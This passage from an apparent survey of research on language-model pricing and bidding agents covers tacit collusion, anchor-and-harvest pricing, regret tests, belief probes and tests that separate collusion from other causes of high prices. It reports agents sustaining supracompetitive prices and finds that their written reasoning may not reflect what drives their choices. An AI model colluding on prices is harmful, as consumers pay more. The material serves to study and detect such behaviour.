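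3. It turns the scores into probabilities, so that better-scoring prices are more likely, and adds a small chance of trying prices a few steps above the most common one.
4. It mixes the result with the agent's own recent prices, so that much of the old distribution remains.

If prices are numbered from lowest to highest, the score of price k is

S_k = v_k − β_fail φ_k − β_loc max(k − m, 0),

where v_k is the recency-weighted profit, φ_k measures how often the price recently sold nothing, and m is the most common price. The β terms are the sizes of the two penalties. When Bichler and colleagues fitted the rule to the agents' behaviour, the penalty for failed sales was close to zero. The downward pull came from the caution about higher prices.

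In self-play, this rule leads to competition even though neither seller models its rival. If both sellers charge 0.230, each serves 500 customers and earns 65. If one draws 0.217, it serves all 1,000 and earns 117, while the other earns nothing. This result favours the lower price for the first seller and counts against 0.230 for the second, so both have reason to shift probability towards lower prices. Attempts to raise the price again usually fail because the more expensive seller has no customers.

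Bichler and colleagues tested the surrogate on runs they had not used to fit it. When it replaced the agent in the market, its final average price was off by 0.020 on average, about one and a half steps on the price grid. The other rules they tried were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The surrogate needed to keep much of the old distribution, because without this feature it undercut standard learning programs in 81 percent of late periods, compared with 59 percent for the real agent. They added the feature only after noticing this problem, but estimated its strength from separate runs.

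The surrogate reproduces what D-S-25 does, but it may not reach decisions the way the model does. It also does not explain how P-R-1 agents keep prices high.

### How quickly standard learners become competitive

Standard learning programs also tend towards competitive prices in this market, but much more slowly. Bichler and colleagues tested seven such programs in all 28 possible pairs, including each program with a copy of itself, for ten million periods. Prices became competitive in 25 of the 28 pairs.

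| Programs in the market | Periods until prices stayed competitive |
|---|---|
| Two with full-information feedback | Up to 10,000 |
| One with full-information feedback | Median of 50,000 |
| None with full-information feedback | Median of about 640,000; about 4 million for the slowest pair |

The clearest exception was two copies of UCB, a program that favours profitable prices and prices it has rarely tried. Their price stayed near the ceiling, at about 0.34.

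A language model can profit from the slow start. When D-S-25 competed for 2,000 periods with four standard programs that saw only their own results, it earned 71 to 72 percent of total profits. These programs were still trying many prices above the competitive level, and in most late periods the agent charged less than they did. A seller could therefore profit from adopting such an agent even if the agent keeps prices low.

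In single runs, P-R-1 earned 63 percent of total profits against Exp3, one of the four slow programs, but only 29 percent against a full-information program that stayed a step or two below it. So P-R-1's advantage over slow learners does not extend to every full-information program.

### Anchor-and-harvest in mixed markets

Because real competitors are unlikely to use identical set-ups, Bichler and colleagues paired P-R-1 with D-S-1, in which the agent gives a distribution based on a summary but does so every period. In the homogeneous market, this produced a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. One agent holds or repeatedly restores a high price (the anchor), and the other wins customers by charging less (the harvest).

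When P-R-1 and D-S-1 could see each other's prices, they reached the top of the price range after about 45 periods. Over the last 100 periods, P-R-1 always charged the ceiling of 0.36. D-S-1 matched that price two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time, it undercut P-R-1 by one step and took every customer. D-S-1 earned 66 percent of the profits, and the market price averaged 0.356.

P-R-1 could have retaliated, but a lasting price war would have been worse for it than tolerating occasional undercutting. It earned about 87 per period on average, whereas two sellers at the highest competitive price earn 13 each. P-R-1 might have earned even more by sometimes undercutting too.

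When D-S-1 could not see P-R-1's price, it inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It charged less than P-R-1 in about three-quarters of the last 100 periods and earned 71 percent of the profits. P-R-1 sometimes cut its price to win customers back and then raised it again. These cycles lowered the market price to about 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. Hiding prices therefore weakened collusion but did not restore competition, even though the same change had a large effect in self-play.

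The set-up does not determine which agent earns more. P-S-1 differs from P-R-1 only in having a summarised history. When the two competed with visible prices on Gemini, P-S-1 earned 86 percent of the profits. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with medium reasoning, P-R-1 earned 96 percent. Without reasoning, both charged the ceiling price and shared the profits equally. All the mixed-market results come from single runs of 300 periods, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

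### Choosing a strategy before deployment

A firm can also influence its agent by giving it a record of earlier games before the agent enters the market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* treats the choice of starting record and instructions as a separate game. Each firm picks a combination of the two from a list, and its payoff is what its agent then earns. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by switching to another combination on the list.

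The agent saw either no record of an earlier game or a record of one against a copy of itself, a Q-learning program that colluded and was hard to exploit, or tit-for-tat. The researchers asked it to find a strategy that earns high profits even against a rival's best reply, asked it to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it, or gave it no extra instructions. They deleted the notes from the earlier game because they described a different opponent.

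With GPT-5 nano, agents mostly went straight to the competitive price, so the researchers compared six set-ups with the larger GPT-5 mini over 50 rounds. Two of the set-ups were equilibria when both firms used them, and produced profits close to the joint optimum. One combined a tit-for-tat record with the instruction to predict and respond, and the other had a record against the Q-learning program and no extra instruction. Cooperation is a patient player's best response to tit-for-tat, so an instruction to respond well to the rival can support collusion even if it doesn't mention collusion.

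Agents given neither a record nor an extra instruction charged the competitive price unless the game started at collusive prices. Fish and colleagues had found collusion with a similar prompt, but the models they used were no longer available. The results might differ because the models were newer or because of another change, such as the number of allowed prices.

In each of the two equilibria, a firm cannot gain by switching to any of the other four set-ups, but it might gain by switching to one of the many that the researchers did not test. The agents also had only four prices to choose from, and the highest was the monopoly price, so an agent that simply picked the highest price would have looked fully collusive.

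Training together can also affect agents' profits. In the same study, Q-learning programs that had trained together could keep a profit gain above 80 percent with little or no further learning. Programs from separate training runs had a gain of about 50 to 70 percent when firms chose their strategies in equilibrium.

### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a result about collusion only if the study describes its whole set-up. A study that claims one design choice caused the result should change only that choice and run each version several times. The checklist below covers the details that are easiest to leave out.

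| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, temperature and reasoning setting | Providers withdraw models, and one setting may change another. Turning on reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra also changed its temperature. |
| The full prompt in its original language | A single sentence about exploration, the horizon or collusion may change prices. |
| Market, allowed prices and benchmarks | A price ceiling or a coarse grid can make ordinary choices look collusive. |
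| What each agent sees of its rivals | One seller may see more than the other. |
| Length and format of the history, including rounding | Rounded prices can hide small cuts. |
| Notes and earlier records | An agent may start with lessons from another game. |
| Units of money in the prompt | Bichler and colleagues multiplied amounts by 20, so their agents saw a cost of 2 euros instead of 0.10. |
| How an answer becomes a price | A program may round the answer to a grid or draw from a distribution. |
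| Time between calls, and whether agents decide together | Both affect how soon an agent can respond to a price cut. |
| Treatment of invalid answers | P-R-1 keeps its old price after an invalid answer, so repeated errors could look like a stable agreement. |
| How the researchers chose the set-up | They may have selected it for the behaviour they later report. |
| Number and length of runs, and which rounds count | A single run or a short final window may be unusual. |

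## Measuring whether agents learn over the rounds

A change in behaviour over the rounds is weak evidence of learning. The two Gemini agents in the b = 15 market cut their output from 5 units to 3.75 in the early rounds, which may show learning, because each agent was responding to what the other had done. They started to raise it again near the end, but this does not show learning, because they had known from the start which round would be the last.

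An experimenter cannot tell from stable behaviour alone whether an agent is able to learn from earlier rounds. An agent that produces 5 units in every round may be ignoring its history. Or it may have calculated the equilibrium from the rules, or picked it up from economics textbooks in its training data, and so have nothing left to learn. To demonstrate learning, the experimenter has to show that the record of earlier rounds caused the agent to choose better.

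### Regret over three rounds

Regret is the standard way to score an agent's choices. It compares the agent's earnings with those of the best fixed action in hindsight. For example, if a rival produces 4, 5 and 6 units over three rounds and the agent produces 3, 4 and 5, regret is the difference between what the agent earned and the most it could have earned by producing the same amount every round against those rival quantities.

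| Round | Rival's output | Agent's output | Agent's profit | Profit from 5 units | Average regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 24 | 25 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 2.33 |

In this game the best fixed output is the best reply to the rival's average output. The rival averaged 5 units, so the agent's best fixed output was also 5. Producing that every round would have earned it 75 instead of 68, so its regret is 7, or 2.33 per round. The last column repeats the calculation after each round, using a best fixed output of 5.5 after the first round, 5.25 after the second and 5 after the third.

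If an agent learns, its average regret falls towards zero. Its total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, which researchers call sublinear regret. If total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the agent's mistakes do not get any smaller on average. Profit alone would be misleading here, since the agent's choices improved but its profit fell from 24 to 20 because its rival had become more aggressive.

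### Why successful cooperation scores badly

Regret leaves out retaliation, so it can make cooperation look like failure. The table shows three pairs of agents that each repeat the same output forever.

| Output of each agent | Profit per round | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (joint optimum) | 28.125 | 3.52 |
| 5 (Nash equilibrium) | 25 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 |

After 100 rounds, each agent in the most profitable pair has a total regret of 352, and this total is still growing linearly. By this measure the agents have failed to learn, although they have found the best outcome available to them.

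Deviating could have greatly reduced their profits. If the rival matched the agent's output from the previous round, an agent that switched permanently to the best deviation, 5.625 units, would earn 31.64 once and 21.09 in each later round. Over 100 rounds it would earn about 2,120, compared with 2,812.5 for cooperating. The Gemini agents show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Agent 1's profit rose from 25 in round 1 to 28.125 in round 5, while the extra profit it could have made from a best reply in that round rose from 0 to 3.52.

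High regret can thus come from cooperation or from incompetence, and profits distinguish the two. Both the top and bottom pairs in the table have positive regret, but only the top pair earns more than the Nash profit. Regret is easier to interpret when the opponent follows a fixed script and so cannot retaliate.

### External and swap regret

The measure used so far is external regret, which compares the agent's whole record with a single fixed action. Swap regret is stricter. To calculate it, the experimenter takes each action the agent used, finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those same rounds, and adds up the gains:

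swap regret = max_φ Σₜ π(φ(xₜ), yₜ) − Σₜ π(xₜ, yₜ),

where xₜ and yₜ are the actions of the agent and its rival in round t, π is the agent's profit, and φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to every action.

Whether low regret means low prices can depend on the difference. Suppose two sellers of identical products have no costs, must charge whole dollars, and compete for one customer per round. Both charge 10 dollars, then 6, 4 and 4, and repeat this cycle. They split every sale, so each earns 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12 dollars per cycle. If one seller instead always charged 4 dollars, it would also earn 12, and no other fixed price would earn more, so both sellers have zero external regret.

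But whenever a seller charged 10 dollars, it could have charged 9 and taken the whole sale, earning 9 instead of 5. Replacing 6 with 5 and 4 with 3 would also have earned it more. The sellers' swap regret is 8 dollars per cycle. Their average price is 6 dollars, although the highest competitive price on this grid is 2.

Bichler and colleagues point out that this difference also applies in their homogeneous market. If two pricing programs both eliminate swap regret, their average profits fall to at most the margin of a single price step. Programs that eliminate only external regret could in theory keep prices well above that level, but in practice they usually did not. Exp3, which targets external regret, ended at competitive prices against all seven programs in the test, including a copy of itself. Still, low external regret alone does not prove that a market is competitive, so a study should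 state which kind of regret it measured.

### Regret tests on language models

Park and colleagues appear to have been the first to systematically measure the regret of language models in repeated games. They mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but also GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The agents played six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, 20 times each. They also played 50 randomly generated games with three players and 50 with four.

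The agents did not see the payoff table. After every round, each agent saw what each of its actions would have earned, then gave probabilities for its next choice. The prompt included an instruction to use the history but did not mention regret.

An experiment of limited length cannot prove that regret is sublinear, so the researchers used two statistical tests. One counts how often average regret fell from one round to the next and compares that count with what coin tosses would give. The other models total regret as a power of time and estimates the exponent. An exponent below 1 means sublinear growth.

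By these tests, the agents had sublinear regret in most games, often with lower regret than two standard learning algorithms. When they explained their choices, they tended to add up or average past payoffs and to randomise, both of which help to keep regret low. In 500-round tests against computer-generated payoffs, GPT-4o learned more slowly than the algorithms. In three of the four settings, its regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, so doubling the rounds multiplied regret by about 1.8. For one of the algorithms, the power was between 0.60 and 0.76. GPT-4o received only a summary of past payoffs in these tests, which may have slowed its learning.

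A summary did hurt GPT-4 in another test. One action was better in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, until at some point one action became better in every round. With the full record, GPT-4 earned more than it would have by always choosing the same action, so its regret was negative. With only the totals for each action, it lacked the order of events it needed, and its regret was much larger than that of the standard algorithms.

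GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed the regret test on two less predictable sequences, where the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In one, the better action again alternated, but the losses contained noise. In the other, the agent first chose its probabilities, and the environment then assigned a loss of 10 points to the likelier action and none to the other. An agent that strongly favours one action each round loses nearly 10 points per round, whereas always playing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5 per round on average. A rival that can predict an agent's next price could exploit the agent in the same way.

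An agent can pass the trend test without learning much. Suppose it makes one large mistake in round 1 and then follows a good habit. Its total regret stays constant after that, so its average regret falls every round. The successive averages also share most of their data, so they are not independent. The results show that these models chose well given what they had seen, but measuring how much of this they learned during the game would require a comparison with agents that saw no history.

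### Observing, believing and acting

Regret also cannot show why an agent decided poorly. The agent may have misread the history, drawn the wrong conclusion about its opponent, or drawn the right one and failed to act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separated these steps by examining the internals of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B).

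In one study, a language model played repeated games against an opponent that chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The model saw the payoffs and every past action, but not the probabilities. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activity just before it answered, and they also asked the language model for them directly. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the language model's stated ones, so an agent's stated beliefs can understate what it has learned from the history.

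The models weighed some rounds more than others. In round 15 of the games with Llama, the probe recovered the opponent's first and latest actions most easily and those from the middle rounds least easily.

The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as the game went on. In one version, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, for instance one that plays A with probability 0.28 and another that plays A with probability 0.63. Each time the model sees an A, the odds of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, whether in round 2 or round 15. Sobotka and colleagues found that the correlation between these ideal updates and the ones they decoded from the models fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's updates were about the right size at first, but it increasingly underreacted to new evidence.

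The models lost more in the last step, when they had to act on their beliefs. In about 95 percent of games, a best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama covered only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded belief would have captured 96.2 percent of the remaining improvement. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when the best reply was B.

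The prompt may account for some of the shortfall. It included a warning that players might adapt their strategies, which was a reason not to rely fully on past frequencies, although this opponent never adapted. The warning cannot explain the preference for A, which stayed with the letter A when the researchers relabelled the actions.

The models also had to answer with a single letter, without first reasoning in writing. Newer models may do better. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions, but it returned in games with three, and a pricing agent usually chooses among many more actions than that.

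### Bidders that did not improve

Auctions offer a simple test of learning because theory often gives an exact bid for every value a bidder can have. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and with three bidders and evenly distributed values, the equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of the value.

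Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, mostly ran single auctions without feedback. GPT-4o had room to improve, since its bids missed the theoretical bid on average by 27.6 percent of that bid's average level in first-price auctions and by 8.7 percent in second-price auctions. But when they showed bidders the results of earlier sealed-bid auctions, they found no meaningful learning effects.

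Language models may still be able to learn to bid despite this result. The repeated tests used GPT-4o, an older model. Auction results are also hard to learn from, because values change from one auction to the next and a bidder in a group of three wins only about a third of the time.

Without any feedback, GPT-5-mini missed the theoretical bid by only 0.1 percent in first-price auctions and 0.2 percent in second-price auctions. Because it started so close to this benchmark, a lack of improvement over repeated auctions would not show whether it can learn. Testing that would require a game whose solution the model cannot work out in advance, such as one where it does not know the demand formula.

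### A proof that agents reach equilibrium

Although these results are mixed, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) argues mathematically that reasoning agents can reach equilibrium in repeated games without further training. In the proof, each agent assigns a probability to each strategy on a list of those its opponent might be using. It updates these probabilities as it observes play, draws one strategy at random according to them, and follows the plan that earns the most over the long run against that strategy. As the wrong strategies become improbable, the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

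By the folk theorem, a repeated game can have both cooperative and competitive equilibria. The proof that agents reach an equilibrium of the repeated game doesn't show which one they will reach or how many rounds they will take. Under similar assumptions, agents that predict only the opponent's next action and respond to it reach a Nash equilibrium of the stage game instead.

Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B play five games against a copy of itself. Each condition had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. A basic agent chose directly, with reasoning switched off. A second agent predicted the opponent's next action before choosing. A third followed the procedure in the proof. The model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and the procedure then simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

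In rounds 190 to 200, nearly all the agents played actions that fit some equilibrium. The exception was the basic agent, which never did so in a game between a seller and a buyer who cannot verify quality. This test is easy to pass because, in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as success, so two agents choosing at random would pass in half the rounds.

In the harder test, agents had to follow a specific cooperative strategy, which the prompt described and told them to expect from their opponents. Agents with the simulation step followed it in at least 99.5 percent of late rounds in every game, and the other two kinds of agent never did. When agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private results, those with the simulation step followed the strategy in 73 to 79 percent of late rounds, and the others in at most 15 percent.

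Whether the results carry over to real rivals depends on how the experiments met the proof's assumptions.

| Assumption | In the experiments | Between rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see all past actions | The prompt included them | True only under full transparency |
| The opponent's real strategy is on the agent's list | The researcher wrote the list for both agents | A rival may use a strategy that is not on it |
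| Play reveals which listed strategies are wrong | One unexpected action rules out a strategy, because the listed strategies contain no randomness | Harder if prices vary at random |
| Agents best-reply to the strategy they infer | The simulation step chose the plan | Depends on whether the firm adds such a step |
| At least one player can commit to a fixed action and, once the others best-reply, earn no less than it could secure against hostile rivals | The researcher chose suitable games | True of the headphone and Cournot markets |

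The experiments therefore satisfy the assumptions largely by design. They are also consistent with what Sobotka and colleagues found, although the two papers seem to disagree. The models in that study often failed to turn a good estimate of the opponent into a good action, and Kang's simulation step does this for the model. Declining belief updates also matter less in Kang's experiments, because a single unexpected action can rule out a strategy. With the simulation step, an off-the-shelf model can carry out a cooperative strategy given in its prompt. The results do not show that it would discover one itself, or how much the agents learned along the way, since the scores cover only the last rounds.

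### A test that separates learning from habit

A scripted opponent avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose an agent in the b = 15 market knows the demand formula and sees its rival's past output. The rival produces 3 units per round for the first 20 rounds, then switches without warning to 9 for the next 20. The agent's best reply is 6 units before the switch and 3 after it. An agent that stayed at 6 would earn nothing after round 20, while one that moved to 3 would earn 9 per round.

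The experimenter compares early and late rounds within each phase, for instance rounds 1 to 5 with rounds 16 to 20. An agent that learns should end each phase closer to the best reply than it began. Each run should count as one observation, because the rounds within a run depend on each other.

The number of rounds the agent takes to adjust after round 20 measures how quickly it responds to a changed opponent. Repeating the test with the change after round 5 would show whether agents respond more slowly after a longer history, as Llama's weakening belief updates suggest.

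A control group plays the same 40 rounds without the history or any notes. These agents cannot know what the rival is doing, so their output depends only on the rules and the model's training. If the agents with a history move from 6 units to 3 and the control group does not, the history caused the change. Both groups' prompts should give the same round number and the same information about when the game ends, since either could affect behaviour.

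The switching rate, the share of rounds in which an agent changes its action, helps describe how the agent reached its final behavior. A rate that starts high and then drops suggests that the agent experimented and settled. A rate near zero from the start suggests that the agent either acted from habit or solved the game immediately, and the control group can help tell which. A high rate does not always indicate confusion, since two friends who take turns between their preferred events switch every evening and coordinate perfectly.

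When two adaptive agents play each other, the experimenter should measure the distance to more than one benchmark. In the Gemini run, total output was 10, 9 and 7.75 in the first three rounds and reached the joint optimum of 7.5 by the fifth. If the experimenter measured only the distance to the Nash total of 10, the agents would seem to be getting steadily worse, even though they were improving relative to the joint optimum.

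## Telling tacit collusion from other causes of high prices

Suppose two language-model agents in the standard logit market settle at prices of about 1.90, far above the Nash price of 1.473 and close to the joint optimum of 1.925. Each agent may be keeping its price high because it expects the other to respond to a cut, which is tacit collusion. But the agents may also have failed to notice that a lower price would earn more. They may be copies of one model that tends to recommend high prices to everyone. Or the prompt may contain a number or phrase that leads the agents to set higher prices. All four explanations are consistent with the same prices, so the prices alone cannot show which is right.

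### A test for each explanation

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment | Force one agent to cut its price for one period, then release it | The rival cuts its price too, and later both return to about 1.90 |
| Poor optimisation | Give the agent a market to itself, or a rival with a fixed price | The agent misses the most profitable price there as well |
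| Prior shared by identical models | Remove the history, or give the sellers different models | Prices are high from the first period without any history, and fall or drift apart when the models differ |
| Anchor in the prompt | Change the suspected number or phrase | The price moves with it |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For instance, training may have given a model a general tendency to avoid price wars, which makes any two copies of it less likely to undercut each other.

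In markets where firms set prices, matching a forced price cut with another cut does not by itself show collusion. A seller punishing the cut lowers its price, but so does an ordinary profit-maximiser, because the best reply to a cheaper rival is usually a lower price. If one seller drops from 1.925 to 1.66, for example, the other's best reply is about 1.55. Later prices distinguish the two. Sellers that only play best replies end up at 1.473, while sellers with a reward-punishment strategy return to the old price, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs did. In the b = 15 Cournot market, the first response is enough to tell them apart.

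### Two agents over 300 periods

Fish and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find the cause of high prices, in experiments that began in December 2023. They first checked for poor optimisation by giving single agents a market without competitors. Of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. From period 101 on, it earned at least 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of periods. In further tests, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

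They then put two GPT-4 agents in the logit market for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written the period before. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program.

Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many strategies. The profit-oriented prompt then repeated the goal and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The exploratory prompt instead encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident. Each prompt was used in 21 runs.

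Prices were supracompetitive with both. The profit-oriented agents charged substantially more, in some runs more than the joint optimum, and their profits were close to the maximum. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods and includes two later variations of the experiment.

| Set-up | Average price | Average profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
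| GPT-4, exploratory prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, exploratory prompt that prefers early profits | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit-oriented prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Joint optimum | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

The price ceiling in the prompt was too high to have anchored the agents' prices, but the prompt's wording had a large effect on them. The exploratory prompt's remark about undercutting seems to have changed what its agents paid attention to. It gave them no new information, since agents with the other prompt already knew that lower prices sell more.

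The monopoly test rules out only the most basic failures to optimise. A monopolist faces the same demand every period and can find the best price by trial and error. A seller with a competitor has to work out what a price cut would earn while the competitor's price is also changing. GPT-4 might manage the first task but not the second.

### Implanting a sentence about price wars

Fish and colleagues split all the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences to study the concerns expressed in them. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from profit-oriented agents. The researchers also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Undercutting was most over-represented among the exploratory agents, while the profit-oriented agents wrote more about staying within a profitable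 price range.

An agent's written reasoning may not describe what drives its prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found little relationship, across nine models, between how faithfully an agent's reasoning reflected its decisions and whether it colluded.

Fish and colleagues therefore tested the notes' effect directly, with a method they call implantation. It works as follows.

1. They pick a run, one of its two agents and a period between 2 and 13, and reset the market to the moment before that period.
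2. They replace the agent's plans with a single sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. They also erase its insights, which might contradict the sentence.
3. They ask for a price and compare it with the one the agent originally set in that period.

Three such sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 comparisons. The researchers repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting. The table gives the average change in price.

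| Implanted advice | All runs | Profit-oriented prompt | Exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each kind of advice had a larger effect on the agents that were less inclined to follow it to begin with. Fish and colleagues conclude that profit-oriented agents are predisposed to avoid price wars, even when their notes do not mention price wars.

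The researchers erased the old notes in both versions, so comparing the two kinds of advice largely removes any effect the erasure itself had on prices. Prices under the two kinds of advice differ by 0.077, or about 17 percent of the distance from the Nash price to the joint optimum, so one sentence has a moderate effect on the next price. The comparisons cover only the early periods, when the agents had little market history to weigh against the advice.

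Implantation shows that an agent charges more when its notes include a warning about a price war. It doesn't show that the rival would start one, so the agent's high price could rest on a mistaken belief about punishment.

### Regressing each price on the rival's last price

To see how agents actually responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated

price now = constant + g × own last price + h × rival's last price,

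using periods 101 to 300. Each run and seller had its own constant, so the estimates do not simply reflect the fact that some runs had higher prices than others.

| | Profit-oriented prompt | Exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| g (own last price) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| h (rival's last price) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

When its rival cut prices by 10 cents for one period, a profit-oriented agent charged about 1 cent below its old price in the next period and half a cent below it in the one after, and the gap kept shrinking from there. The exploratory agents responded by only about a fifth of a cent, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that was steeper in the runs with higher prices.

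The pattern is also consistent with ordinary competition. Near the Nash price, a seller that played its best reply to the rival's last price would cut its own price by about 4 cents for every 10 cents the rival had cut, which is four times the profit-oriented agents' response. A positive h is therefore not enough to tell punishment from best replies.

The measured responses are also too weak to deter undercutting at the joint optimum. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one permanently drops to 1.66. According to the regression, the other eventually lowers its price by about a fifth of the difference, to 1.87. The first seller then earns about 39 per period, up from 33.75, so a patient agent that knew its rival would respond this mildly would undercut it.

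Two readings remain. The agents may have been ready to punish a large price cut much more severely than the small price changes that normally occurred. A regression on normal play cannot detect this. Or the profit-oriented agents may never have discovered that undercutting was profitable, perhaps because their prompt warned them against unprofitable actions. Forcing an agent to cut its price would help decide between them. Fish and colleagues' method would allow this, because they could reset their runs to any period, but their analysis relies on prices the agents chose themselves.

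### Robustness checks and a newer model

Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random shocks to demand, gave one seller a better product, or paired a profit-oriented agent with an exploratory one. The random shocks did not test Green and Porter's theory, however, because the agents still saw each other's prices and did not have to infer price cuts from low sales.

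In the mixed pairs, the profit-oriented agents charged less than they did against each other, so they were not following a fixed pricing habit. But they still charged more and earned less than their exploratory rivals. If they were trying to punish undercutting, the punishment was too mild to make undercutting unprofitable.

The test of patience gave a less clear result. Reward and punishment should weaken when agents put less weight on future profits, so the researchers told GPT-4 agents that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones. Prices hardly changed over 12 runs, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that the new wording made the agents think more about the future. The result is weak evidence against reward and punishment because the instruction did not specify how strongly to prefer early profits. An agent with a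 discount factor of 0.95 also prefers them but is patient enough to sustain the joint optimum.

Stronger wording has a larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues told patient agents to avoid collusion without explaining how, the agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, so the model has no fixed preference for high prices. But agents that only stopped colluding should have moved to the Nash price of 1.47. The lower price suggests that they followed the tone of the instruction instead of recalculating the most profitable price.

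In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-oriented condition 21 times with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Prices were again above the competitive level, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, but they earned 27.19 on average, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, periods or runs. The more capable model still set high prices, but it fell further short of the maximum profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. The implantation and regression results come from GPT-4, so GPT-5.2 may have set its prices for different reasons.

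Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both bid v and earn nothing. Over 12 runs per prompt, agents told that lower winning bids bring higher profits often bid well below v and earned an average of 0.115v per auction, while agents told that higher bids win more often bid close to v and earned 0.006v. Two bidders who both bid almost nothing would earn 0.5v each, so even the first group got less than a quarter of the possible gain. As in the pricing experiments, one true statement about the market changed how hard the agents competed.

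### When both sellers ask the same model

High prices could also arise without threats if competing sellers take advice from the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this possibility mathematically. Two sellers each charge a high or a low price, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, where r is between 1 and 2 and measures how profitable high prices are. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the low-price seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. The following table shows the payoffs for r = 1.5.

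| | Seller 2: high | Seller 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Seller 1: low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

In each round, the model is in a high-price mode with probability θ and otherwise in a low-price mode. Both sellers face the same mode, but each gets a separate recommendation, which matches the mode with probability ρ. Cao and Hu call ρ the output fidelity. After every b rounds, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. If high-price recommendations earned more on average than low-price ones, θ rises, and otherwise it falls.

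Suppose θ starts at one half. If ρ is 0.85, sellers that received a high-price recommendation earn 2.62 on average and those that received a low-price one earn 2.38, so the retraining favours high prices. If ρ is 0.7, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, so the retraining favours low prices.

At a fidelity of 0.85, high prices look better even though either seller would have earned more in any given round by charging the low price. This happens because a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival that received the same advice, so the retraining attributes profits to the recommendation that actually came from the rival's high price.

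The critical fidelity is

ρ_c = ½ [1 + √((2 − r)/r)],

or about 0.789 for r = 1.5. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where the model starts. For ρ = 0.85, a θ below 0.154 falls to zero, while a higher one moves to 0.846, where each seller charges the high price about 74 percent of the time. If ρ is 1, the model ends up recommending only high prices from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

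These results apply when the provider retrains on very large batches. With small batches, chance can push a model from the collusive range into the competitive one. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of four batch sizes, starting from θ = 0.5 with ρ = 0.85.

| Rounds between retrainings (b) | Runs that ended in collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 100% |

They argue that real batches are large, because providers release major new versions only every 6 to 12 months, and that a model trained on business texts probably starts in the collusive range. If a model started below 0.154, large batches would instead make competition more certain.

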